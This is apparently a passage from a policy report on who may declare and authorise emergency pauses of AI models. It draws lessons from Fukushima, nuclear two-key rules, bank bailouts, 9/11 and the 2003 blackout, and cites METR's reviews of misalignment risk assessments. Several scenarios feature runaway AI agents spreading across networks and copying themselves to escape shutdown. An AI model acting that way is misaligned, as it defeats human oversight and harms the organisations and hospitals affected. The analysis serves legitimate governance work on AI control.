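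An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him over 16 deaths but not the other 13, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports. A year later the Supreme Court upheld the six acquittals and his conviction.

The outcome fairly places responsibility for the public message on the official who gave it. But "unlikely" was poor advice even though it was accurate. A seismologist may reasonably call a 1% chance unlikely, yet a family who could spend a few nights in their car would want to know about it, because C is small for them and L could be their lives. The experts never separated the probability from the judgement that people could stay at home. They also had a duty, if not a legal one, to correct the energy theory in public as soon as they heard it.

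### Fukushima: politicians in the control room

After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japanese law required the prime minister to declare a nuclear emergency. The industry minister, Banri Kaieda, brought the request to Prime Minister Naoto Kan at about 5:40 p.m. Kan questioned officials about the legal basis, left to meet other party leaders and issued the declaration just after 7 p.m.

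From then on, Kan's office got involved in smaller and smaller details. The next morning, Kan flew to the plant to press its manager, Masao Yoshida, to release steam from a reactor. That evening, workers were about to pump seawater into the reactor, and Kan asked whether this could restart a nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear Safety Commission chair Haruki Madarame replied that the possibility was not zero. While the discussion continued, a representative of TEPCO, the plant's owner, phoned Yoshida from Kan's office and told him to stop pumping because the prime minister had not approved it. Yoshida pretended to comply but told his staff to keep pumping.

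Almost any risk is "not zero." Kan needed to hear that a chain reaction was very unlikely and that leaving the reactor dry was far more dangerous. Everybody wanted to cool the fuel, so there was hardly any political choice to make, and the decision should have stayed with Yoshida.

The investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the intervention by Kan's office had disrupted the chain of command and wasted time at the plant. Kan had some excuse, because TEPCO and the regulator kept him badly informed. On the flight that morning, Madarame had told him that a hydrogen explosion would not happen, but one destroyed the reactor building that afternoon. A leader whose advisers have just been badly wrong will want to check the details personally, and a rule against meddling probably won't stop that.

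Evacuation, by contrast, involved a trade-off that reactor engineers could not settle. Each wider zone reduced people's exposure to radiation but forced more frail patients to move, and dozens of them died during or soon after the journey. Politicians were right to make that decision, but officials did not give them computer forecasts of where the radiation might spread, which could have helped.

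### What an AI institute should send to ministers

In the earlier example, the hospital agent had spread to two banks by 10:30 on a Saturday night. An institute could fit the information a minister needs on one page.

| Item | What the institute might write |
|---|---|
| Probability | 10% that the agent disrupts more organisations before morning |
| Confidence | Low. The plausible range is 3% to 25%, based on logs from one bank |
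| Dissent | One of six analysts thinks a criminal is controlling the agent and could switch it to another model |
| Options | Suspend the supplier's account, which affects 40 customers; or cut off the model nationwide, which also disables drug charts in some hospitals |
| Time left | Suspending the account will probably work until 2 a.m.; after that the agent may have other ways to run |

The row on confidence is the easiest to leave out, but a recent review of Anthropic's safety claims shows why it matters. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the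 models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A minister who heard only that independent experts agreed with the company would mistake this for good news about the safeguards, when the reassurance might not apply to the next model. METR's reviewers had also seen only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

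METR had more access for a second review in November, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence allowed several readings, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the experts reached their conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards cannot rest on judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. In an emergency, ministers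 should at least be able to see the evidence withheld from the public.

The institute should not decide alone how many cancelled operations to accept in exchange for a lower risk of failed payments, or whether hospitals should keep access to a model when banks lose it. Ministers should leave engineers to choose which servers to disconnect first. If there would be no time to consult ministers during an incident, they can set the threshold beforehand, for instance by telling the institute to suspend an account when the chance of further spread passes 5%.

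With a fixed threshold, an analyst who privately favours a shutdown may be tempted to report 6% when their real estimate is 4%, and nobody can prove from one incident that the number was wrong. The institute could record every estimate with its author's name, including those for incidents that came to nothing, and compare them with what happened. Over a few dozen incidents, the comparison would start to show which analysts habitually skew their estimates.

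## When should two bodies have to agree before an emergency is declared?

A second body can catch a mistaken or slanted estimate before anyone acts on it, but it can also refuse to agree when the emergency is real, or be unreachable. A two-key rule, which requires both bodies to agree, therefore suits severe measures that are hard to undo. For mild measures against a fast threat, requiring a second body's agreement usually does more harm than good.

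### The Thor missiles

From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in England, each with a nuclear warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In February 1958 the British and American governments had agreed that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision".

*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how Britain and the United States shared control of missile launches. American orders went from Strategic Air Command to the squadrons through an American headquarters in Britain, and British orders went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

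The keys gave each government a veto over the other, which would have been useful even if both had the same intelligence. Nobody expected these two officers to reassess whether the Soviet Union was attacking. A two-key rule for AI could likewise guard against one-sided action, or it could guard against error. The second body needs different interests to prevent one-sided action and different evidence to catch errors.

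The Thor rule had to be fast as well as safe. Under the original plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads separately, and readying a missile could have taken 57 hours. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 the governments therefore decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes but left the American key as almost the only American control.

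That key was not very secure. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers set about fixing the fault, but another officer recalled that finding ways round the dual keys was "a game we all played". An AI shutdown has a similar weakness. A developer's engineers can usually switch off a model whether or not two officials have signed, so a second signature protects users only if the developer checks for it.

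The keys also covered only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross, who commanded Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He later said he had tried to reach Strategic Air Command but "there was no one at the end of the phone", though one of his senior officers remembered continuous contact. If Cross was right, the two headquarters could not talk when they were most likely to need to.

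### Three keys for a failed bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000 and takes over banks that fail. Since 1991 it has normally had to wind up a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if depositors above the limit lose money. Congress imposed this rule after a banking crisis in the 1980s, when regulators often kept troubled banks open, which made the eventual losses larger.

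The *systemic risk exception* lets the FDIC spend more than the cheapest method would require if the Treasury Secretary determines that the cheapest method would have "serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that another action would avoid or reduce them. The Secretary can do this only on the written recommendation of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, and must consult the President. The Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must therefore all agree. The President's agreement is not formally required, although few Secretaries would go ahead against the President's wishes.

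On Friday 10 March 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank after a run on its deposits. About 88% of the deposits were uninsured, and at first the FDIC moved only the insured ones to a new bank. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, staff at the FDIC and Federal Reserve spent the weekend collecting figures on withdrawals from other banks. They feared that more banks would fail and that companies would be unable to pay their employees. Treasury staff consulted asset managers and venture capital firms, some of whose businesses stood to lose money.

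Both boards voted unanimously for the exception. On Sunday, the day New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, the Treasury Secretary invoked it for both banks. Every depositor was safe, and the process had taken about two days. That is quick for three public bodies, but the weekend had slowed the crisis, and it would not slow a runaway AI agent.

GAO concluded that the decision had probably helped to prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the following week and then stabilised. But the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme on the same Sunday, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the decision. An earlier review, GAO (2023), found that regulators had not escalated their supervision of the two banks in time. The three parties that had to agree acted quickly at the end, but they could not make up for the supervisors' earlier delay.

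Others thought the officials had gone too far. The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The briefing also warns that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and notes that the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation. Skinner (2025), in *Financial Stability and Bank Agency Discretion*, argues that the guarantee and the lending programme together protected depositors far more widely than Congress had meant to allow without its approval. Requiring several bodies to approve the use of one power does little to limit what agencies can do by combining it with another.

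Officials have also found ways to act before every required body has agreed. In 2008 and 2009 they announced five measures that depended on the exception, but auditors found that the Treasury had made the formal determination for only three. An announcement could calm markets by itself, and it did not trigger the duty to consult the President or notify Congress. A minister's announcement that a model was about to go offline could likewise lead hospitals to disconnect it before the second body had voted.

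### What a second key does to the errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985; published as a journal article in 1986), examines how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. It compares a "hierarchy", where two evaluators must both approve a project, with a "polyarchy", where either may approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

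The same holds for declaring emergencies. Suppose that each of two judges raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no emergency, and misses 20% of real emergencies. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake does not make the other's more likely. If both must agree, a false declaration requires two false alarms, but a single miss is enough to prevent a justified one:

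false alarms = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

misses = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

If either may act, the reverse is true:

false alarms = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

misses = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

The judges also have to be available. If officials can reach each one within the hour 90% of the time, the chance that a given judge is reached and recognises a real emergency is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance that both do so is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.28 × 0.28), or about 92%.

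| Rule | False alarms | Real emergencies missed | Real emergencies declared within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 0.25% | 36% | 52% |
| One judge decides | 5% | 20% | 72% |
| Either of two may act | 9.75% | 4% | 92% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.7% | 10% | 81% |

The first two columns of percentages assume that everyone is available. On these numbers, a two-of-three rule beats a single judge on every measure, but a government would have to find a third competent body. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that a project takes longer to evaluate when people review it one after another than when they review it at the same time, so an official seeking two approvals should call both bodies at once.

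### A refusal differs from an unanswered call

The choice between requiring one judge's approval and requiring both matters only when the judges disagree. Suppose one warning in 100 is real, so 100,000 warnings include 1,000 real ones and 99,000 false ones. The judges will disagree about 320 of the real ones and 9,405 of the false ones, so a disputed warning has a 320 / 9,725, or about 3.3%, chance of being real.

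The shutdown in the previous section's first example was worthwhile above a probability of 4.8%. A disputed warning puts the probability at only 3.3%, so both judges should have to agree before ordering that shutdown. Either judge should be able to order agencies alerted and evidence collected, because the threshold for those steps was about 1%.

If one judge raises the alarm and nobody can reach the other, the probability that the warning is true is about 14%, well above the government's threshold for a shutdown. A rule that treats failure to reach a judge as a refusal would block shutdowns that meet this threshold, because only a refusal is evidence that the warning is false.

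The result also depends on how often warnings are real. If one in ten is real, a disputed warning has a 27% chance of being real, and one judge's alarm is enough to justify even the shutdown. Strict conditions for raising a warning can therefore reduce the need for a second judge to agree.

### When both judges read the same log

Two judges who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. Suppose both use a developer's log that falsely indicates an emergency in 4% of harmless cases, and both always believe it. Each judge also makes a few errors independently, for a total false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance that both raise a false alarm is then about 4%, sixteen times the 0.25% in the table. If they shared all their errors, the second judge would add delay without improving accuracy.

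The bank regulators' decisions in March 2023 were far from independent. The regulators collected data together, and FDIC lawyers sent draft material to Treasury staff, among others, and revised it where they thought appropriate. The Treasury could therefore comment on a recommendation that its own Secretary was about to judge. Two unanimous votes reached this way are weaker evidence of an emergency than two votes by boards that had worked separately. Cooperation also helped, because each agency knew things about the banks it supervised that the others did not.

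A rule for AI incidents could keep most of those benefits by letting the two bodies share raw evidence immediately but requiring each to record its own probability estimate before seeing the other's. Having different sources would help more. If a testing institute examines the model while a cyber agency looks at traffic on the affected networks, a misleading log from the developer would fool only one of them.

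Judges may also become less careful if they know somebody else will check their work. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, evaluators in a hierarchy rationally apply a looser standard than those in a polyarchy. This reduces misses but weakens the protection against false alarms. If each judge's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 15%, the rate at which both raised a false alarm together would rise ninefold, from 0.25% to 2.25%. The record of past estimates proposed in the previous section would make it easier to notice judges becoming less careful.

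Both judges can also be unavailable for the same reason. If an AI agent disrupts the phone network, or the emergency happens on a public holiday, the chance of reaching both may be far below 81%, the figure for two independent 90% chances.

### Which measures need two keys?

A launched missile cannot be recalled, and the FDIC could hardly have taken back the depositors' money the following week, so both decisions were good candidates for requiring more than one body to agree. For AI, the strongest candidates are deleting a model's weights, cutting power to a data centre and keeping a widely used model offline for weeks. Deleting the weights might also destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

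One body's approval should be enough to alert other agencies, make a developer preserve its records, or suspend a single customer's account for a few hours. If the decision is wrong, somebody can reverse it and compensate the customer. Waiting for a second body to agree could give an AI agent time to copy itself elsewhere, which may be much harder to reverse.

However, a short measure is not always reversible. Cutting off a model for an hour could kill a patient if a hospital has no other way to read its drug charts. The number of bodies that must agree should therefore depend on how long the order lasts, who uses the model, and whether they have a backup. A government could work this out in advance for the most widely used models.

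### Starting and ending an emergency

The rule for ending a shutdown need not match the rule for starting one. If either body can end a shutdown, it continues only while both support it. With the error rates above, a justified shutdown would then have a 36% chance of being wrongly ended. If both bodies had to agree to end it, that chance would fall to 4%, but a needless shutdown would continue 9.75% of the time.

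Early in an emergency, ending a shutdown too soon may be worse than ending it too late, because dormant copies of an agent could start running again. If two bodies agreed to the shutdown, lifting it in the first few days should therefore require both to agree. After that, it should lapse on a fixed date unless both renew it. By then they will have much more evidence, so a body that still sees no danger is less likely to be wrong.

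If a shutdown has no expiry date, requiring several bodies to agree to end it favours whoever started it. In June 2026, for example, one department imposed the restrictions on Anthropic's models, but several agencies had a say in lifting them. Caution about restoring a dangerous model can justify involving more agencies in lifting restrictions than in imposing them, but it gives less reason to make customers wait for agencies to find time to reply.

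### Deadlock, blame and capture

The most obvious objection to requiring two bodies to agree is that they may deadlock, and American financial law has a remedy for this. Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury Secretary can ask a federal court to let the FDIC take over a failing financial company whose directors object. If the court does not rule within 24 hours, the request is granted automatically. The two-thirds board votes required for such a takeover count only members "then serving", so empty seats cannot block it.

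Twenty-four hours is too long for an agent that spreads in minutes, but the principle would work with a one-hour deadline. Either judge could propose a declaration, and silence from the other would count as consent after an hour. With the earlier figures, 66% of real emergencies would lead to a declaration by the deadline, compared with 52% if both had to answer. False alarms would rise from about 0.2% to 1.1%, still far below the 5% for a single judge. In most of the remaining failures, a judge would have considered the evidence and got it wrong.

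If silence counts as consent, an official could abuse the rule by sending a request at three in the morning, or by ignoring one to avoid an awkward decision. The government should require calls to a staffed emergency line and a named deputy. An order that rests on silence should expire sooner than one that both bodies approved. If the second official received the request and did not answer, the record should show that they consented.

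Blame-shifting is harder to prevent. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the more approvals a decision requires, the less any one person's judgement matters. It would be harder for one body to blame the other if a record showed when each received the evidence, how it voted and why. The bank exception goes further. GAO must review every use of it, and a recent law also requires the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision. But reviewing only the uses of a power misses the cases where officials wrongly refused to use it, so an AI law should require a review of refusals too.

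The second body may also be captured, meaning that it serves somebody else's interests. Its staff may refuse a justified shutdown because they hope to work for a developer, or approve any shutdown that the minister who appointed them wants. Fixed terms, a different appointing authority and rules on conflicts of interest all help. Requiring two of three bodies to agree offers more direct protection, since one captured body can neither block an order nor approve it alone.

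### Who could hold the keys for AI?

The main bills in the U.S. House would require one official to consult others but not to get their consent. Lawmakers who wanted to require a second body's consent would have several bodies to choose from, none of them ideal.

| Jurisdiction | First key | Possible second key | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Homeland Security Secretary, with CISA's advice | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI's advice | Both serve the same President |
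| European Union | The Commission, through the AI Office | The scientific panel | The panel gets developers' evidence through the AI Office |
| United Kingdom | A Cabinet Office minister, with AISI's advice | The NCSC | Both belong to the same government |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The Party leads both |

All four pairs could help catch technical errors, because the two bodies in each have at least partly different expertise. They offer much less protection against a political leader who wants a shutdown for improper reasons. In the United States, if the Commerce Secretary were one of the two required to agree, CAISI would be a worse choice for the other than Homeland Security, because CAISI's staff work for the Secretary.

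The better American model is an independent board with fixed terms and its own technical staff, but Congress would have to create it. A court could take on part of the board's role sooner. Judges are poorly placed to decide within an hour whether an AI agent is out of control, so the first short order should not require their approval. They could decide within a day or two whether officials had followed the law and had evidence for extending the order.

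The developer's agreement should not be legally required to declare an emergency, because its revenue depends on keeping the model running. A shutdown will still need its cooperation in practice, since its engineers have to carry out the order. The developer should have to give both bodies its evidence and warn them which customers a shutdown would endanger, but it should remain free to switch off its own model without waiting for either body.

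## Who may act when leaders cannot be reached in time?

A subordinate may act without asking if a leader or a law gave permission beforehand. Otherwise, whoever is on duty must wait or act without permission. Advance permission is easiest to defend when harm is growing fast and the step is short and reversible, such as pausing an AI model for a few hours, and hardest to defend when the step can't be undone.

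### Succession, delegation and pre-delegated authority

Suppose a minister has the power to order an AI model offline. *Succession* determines who takes over all the minister's powers if the minister dies, resigns or becomes seriously ill. *Delegation* lets someone else use one of those powers while the minister is still in office, though the delegate may have to ask first. A delegate with *pre-delegated authority* does not have to ask, as long as the stated conditions hold.

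Good succession rules are not enough, because most leaders who cannot be reached are alive and well but asleep, on a plane or on another call. On 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was in good health aboard Air Force One, but his line to the White House shelter kept cutting out. The British rule that lets a senior minister make emergency regulations alone in case of serious delay still requires someone to find one. The American Kill Switch bill does not name a deputy for the Homeland Security Secretary. The dispute over whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive in June 2026 suggests that companies need deputies too.

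### Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons

In the 1950s a Soviet attack might have killed the American president or cut his communications before he could order a response. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave several top commanders permission to use nuclear weapons without asking him. The basic authorisation dates from 22 May 1957, and he approved detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

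*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes when certain commanders could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. These commanders included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act only when they had no time or no means to consult higher authority, and only against a major attack, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or an assault on large American forces abroad. The permission lasted "only until it is possible" to reach the President or whoever was acting for him. Separate instructions to Strategic Air Command, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, refer to a nuclear attack confirmed through procedures the President had approved, when nobody could reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

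Eisenhower reviewed the drafts himself because he worried that a commander might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In November 1959 he asked the Deputy Secretary of Defense to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

The instructions were still broad. They did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a tank invasion. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The public did not learn of them until the early 1980s.

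Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had reason to fear a leak because allies might have restricted or expelled American forces. A rule for pausing AI models needs much less secrecy. Hospitals can prepare for an outage only if they know one is possible. The government might still keep some technical details of the trigger confidential so that attackers cannot avoid it.

### 11 September 2001: a late order and an early one

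The hijacking procedures in force on the morning of 11 September 2001 assumed that there would be time to get permission. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, air traffic controllers had to tell their supervisors, who told managers all the way up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A coordinator there would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the centre would seek approval from the Secretary of Defense's office. The order would then go down through NORAD, the air defence command. The fighter was supposed to follow five miles behind the hijacked plane and watch it.

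The times below come from that statement and from the final report of the 9/11 Commission.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:34–8:38 | Boston controllers bypass the chain and contact the military directly |
| 8:46 | Fighters receive orders to launch, after General Larry Arnold says "we'd get permission later"; the first plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:36 | Cleveland controllers ask about military help with United 93 and learn that people well above them must decide |
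| 9:42 | Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, orders all aircraft to land |
| 10:03 | United 93, the last hijacked plane, crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | NORAD's north-eastern sector first hears about United 93 |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage an approaching plane |
| 10:18 | Cheney phones Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | The order goes out to NORAD staff by instant message |

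The authorisation to shoot came at least seven minutes after the last hijacked plane had crashed, and it did not reach the NORAD pilots over Washington because officers in the north-eastern sector were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The officers told them only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Meanwhile, General David Wherley of the Air National Guard had heard from the Secret Service that the White House wanted fighters in the air. He told pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards that they could decide for themselves whether to shoot, so two groups of fighters were over Washington at the same time under very different orders.

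Cheney's authority to give the order was also unclear. Bush was still president, and the military chain of command normally runs from the president to the defence secretary and does not include the vice president. Cheney said that Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call, and Bush remembered such a conversation, but the Commission found no written record of it. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, did not discuss the order with Cheney until 10:39.

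Earlier permission to shoot would not by itself have stopped United 93, because the military did not know about the hijacking until after the plane had crashed. It might have led fighters to shoot down innocent people. Delta 1989, which was thought to be hijacked, was an ordinary flight that landed safely in Cleveland. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised fighters to "take out" an aircraft a few miles from the White House, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

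Sliney's order worked much better, although it was his first day in the job and nobody had ever grounded all American air traffic before. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident. He did not need to know which planes the hijackers controlled, which nobody knew. If he had been wrong, he would have stranded many passengers, but the planes could have taken off again. A more cautious manager might have asked FAA headquarters first. When the command centre asked headquarters about fighters for United 93 at 9:49, the person who answered said that "everybody just left the room".

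### The 2003 blackout: operators who did not cut power

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The computers of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, began to fail at 2:14 p.m., and three of its main transmission lines failed after 3:05. Another important line disconnected just before 4:06, and by 4:12 the north-eastern grid had split into disconnected sections.

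Operators can relieve an overloaded grid by deliberately cutting off some customers, which engineers call *load shedding*. Investigators estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider collapse, but nobody did this. The cut would have been about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area the blackout eventually hit.

Under voluntary industry rules, operators were already supposed to shed load rather than risk a wider collapse. But FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped working and its staff did not realise how much trouble they were in, so having permission in advance was of little use. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that the task force blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of the reactive power that keeps voltage stable.

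The task force recommended compulsory reliability rules, and Congress provided for them in 2005. Grid operators must now act to keep their part of the system reliable, and they can cut off customers without first asking a regulator or a politician. The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut power under approved guidelines. An operator who blacks out Cleveland to save New York will get complaints from Cleveland, while people in New York won't know they were spared. An officer who pauses an AI model in time to prevent harm will likewise get complaints from its users, while the people protected won't know it.

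### Germany: a power that one minister may not use alone

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) found this incompatible with the right to life and human dignity where innocent people were on board. Giving the decision to someone else could not have solved that problem, because nobody may order such a shootdown and so no leader can delegate the power to do it.

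The Act also let the defence minister decide alone, in urgent cases, to deploy the armed forces in a disaster affecting more than one German state. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) ruled that the constitution gives this decision to the chancellor and ministers as a body, even in an emergency. Neither they nor parliament, by ordinary law, can hand it to one minister. Other articles of the constitution contain exceptions for urgency, but this one does not, and the judges refused to infer one from the need to protect the public. The court declared the minister's power void on 20 March 2013 (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013). The air force may still help a disoriented pilot without a cabinet decision, as long as it does not use force or threats.

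For a disaster within one German state, the constitution does not specify which federal body decides. The government used this freedom in a drone bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025). Under the old rule, the defence minister decided personally, in consultation with the interior minister. The bill gives the decision to the defence ministry, so that it can be delegated to officials or officers. The ministry must inform the interior ministry at once. The bill allows the armed forces to use weapons only against unmanned aircraft, which avoids the problem of killing innocent passengers.

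The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 February 2026 (Reuters, *Germany expands military powers to fight drones*, 2026), and the upper house approved it on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026). The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) records two main objections. The Greens thought the bill left the authorities too much room to push responsibility onto each other, and the Left Party thought it exceeded the constitutional limits on using the military at home.

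Under these rulings, an officer with delegated authority could act within minutes against drones over Munich, but if the same emergency also affected Stuttgart, in another state, the whole cabinet would have to decide. The rulings concern soldiers, so they would not by themselves prevent Germany from letting a civilian agency pause an AI model. But an AI law that named different decision-makers for local and national incidents would create the same difficulty, because an AI agent can cross a state border in seconds.

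### What a delay costs when harm doubles

Suppose that an AI agent is breaking into company networks on a weekday afternoon. At 2 p.m. it has reached 10 organisations, and the number doubles every 30 minutes. After *t* minutes it has reached:

10 × 2^(t/30)

The full chain of command takes 150 minutes to stop the agent, while a duty officer with pre-delegated authority needs 60.

| Time | Organisations reached without a pause | Full chain | Delegated pause |
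|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 10 | The AI institute receives a warning | The AI institute receives a warning |
| 2:30 | 20 | The institute confirms it | The duty officer confirms it and orders a pause |
| 3:00 | 40 | A lead department takes charge | The developer pauses the model |
| 3:30 | 80 | Officials brief the minister | |
| 4:00 | 160 | The minister signs an order | |
| 4:30 | 320 | The developer pauses the model | |

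The harm doubles five times before the full chain acts, a 32-fold increase, but only twice before the delegated pause, a fourfold increase. Acting 90 minutes sooner therefore spares 280 organisations.

The advantage depends heavily on the doubling time. If the number of organisations reached doubled only every three hours, it would be about 13 by 3:00 and 18 by 4:30, and waiting for the minister would usually be better. If it doubled every five minutes, it would double 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase, before even the delegated pause took effect. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of easy targets, so the formula overestimates the harm from long delays.

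A mistaken pause also does harm. Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same model to read drug charts, and that the warning is false. The model goes offline at 3:00, the minister cancels the pause at 4:30, and restarting takes another half hour, so the hospitals lose a combined 400 hours of service. If each hour costs $50,000 in postponed treatment and extra staff, the total is $20 million. If each hour also carries a one-in-1,000 chance that a patient dies, the pause causes 0.4 deaths on average. A government that values a life at $10 million would add $4 million, bringing the total to $24 million.

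Suppose each organisation spared avoids $1 million of damage, so a justified pause prevents $280 million in total. The pause costs the hospitals roughly the same whether the warning is true or false. It is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the warning is true exceeds 24/280, or about 9%.

If the hospitals had no other way to read the charts and the risk of death were 20 times higher, the pause would cause eight deaths on average. It would then cost $100 million, and the threshold would rise to about 36%. A tested backup that cut the total cost to $2 million would bring the threshold below 1%. A government that wants its officers to be able to act quickly should therefore make sure hospitals have backups.

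### When advance permission is defensible

The four cases suggest six conditions for authorizing an official to act without asking first. A rule for pausing an AI model could meet them as follows.

| Condition | What the rule might require |
|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | An agent is spreading between organisations, and its operator has failed to stop it within 30 minutes |
| Limited action | The officer may stop the model from running software tools, and may take it offline only if that fails |
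| Reversibility | The developer keeps the model and its records intact, ready to restore service |
| Immediate notice | The officer tells the minister, the developer and affected hospitals within ten minutes |
| Ratification | The pause ends after four hours unless the minister or a named deputy confirms it |
| Legal protection | An officer who reasonably and honestly believed that the conditions held cannot be sued or dismissed for acting |

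Eisenhower's instructions had a fairly narrow trigger and an end point, but no commander could have reversed a nuclear strike. Sliney's order was very broad but easy to reverse. A government can therefore accept a looser trigger when a mistake would do little damage, but should demand a stricter one when a mistake would harm hospitals.

The provision on ratification needs the most careful drafting. On 11 September Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order to engage. The call took two minutes and left a written record, which the earlier conversation lacked. An AI rule should require the same kind of record, including the evidence available at the time.

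If nobody ratifies the pause, it should lapse. The previous section suggested that a second body's silence could count as consent to starting a measure, but continuing one is less urgent and should require explicit approval. The earlier hospital example allowed twelve hours for ratification because ministers were asleep, but four hours should be enough on a weekday afternoon. If the incident has cut communications, the rule could let the officer extend the pause once, with a second body's agreement.

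A minister who disagrees should be able to end the pause immediately, but doing so should not make the officer's original decision unlawful. If it did, officers would phone the minister first, and the advance permission would save no time. Ratifying a pause should not authorise anything more drastic, such as deleting the model.

### Mistakes, democracy and automatic pauses

As with the two judges in the previous section, false alarms become more likely when more people can act alone. An AI institute should therefore give this authority to the officer on duty, not to everybody on the rota. A pause could also lead banks to disconnect more systems if they took it as proof of an attack. The officer should say plainly in the notice that the pause is a precaution, and explain how strong the evidence is.

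The objection about democratic control is more serious. The political scientist Peter Roman, whom Burr quotes, asked why civilian leaders had "willingly reduced their control" over nuclear weapons. But refusing to delegate does not guarantee that elected leaders will decide. Arnold launched fighters first and sought permission later, and Wherley treated a relayed phone message as permission to shoot. A rule that elected politicians have debated and published gives them more control than improvisation does. They can narrow it after each use if the officer must report every pause to the legislature. Secret permission, like Eisenhower's, lacks this advantage.

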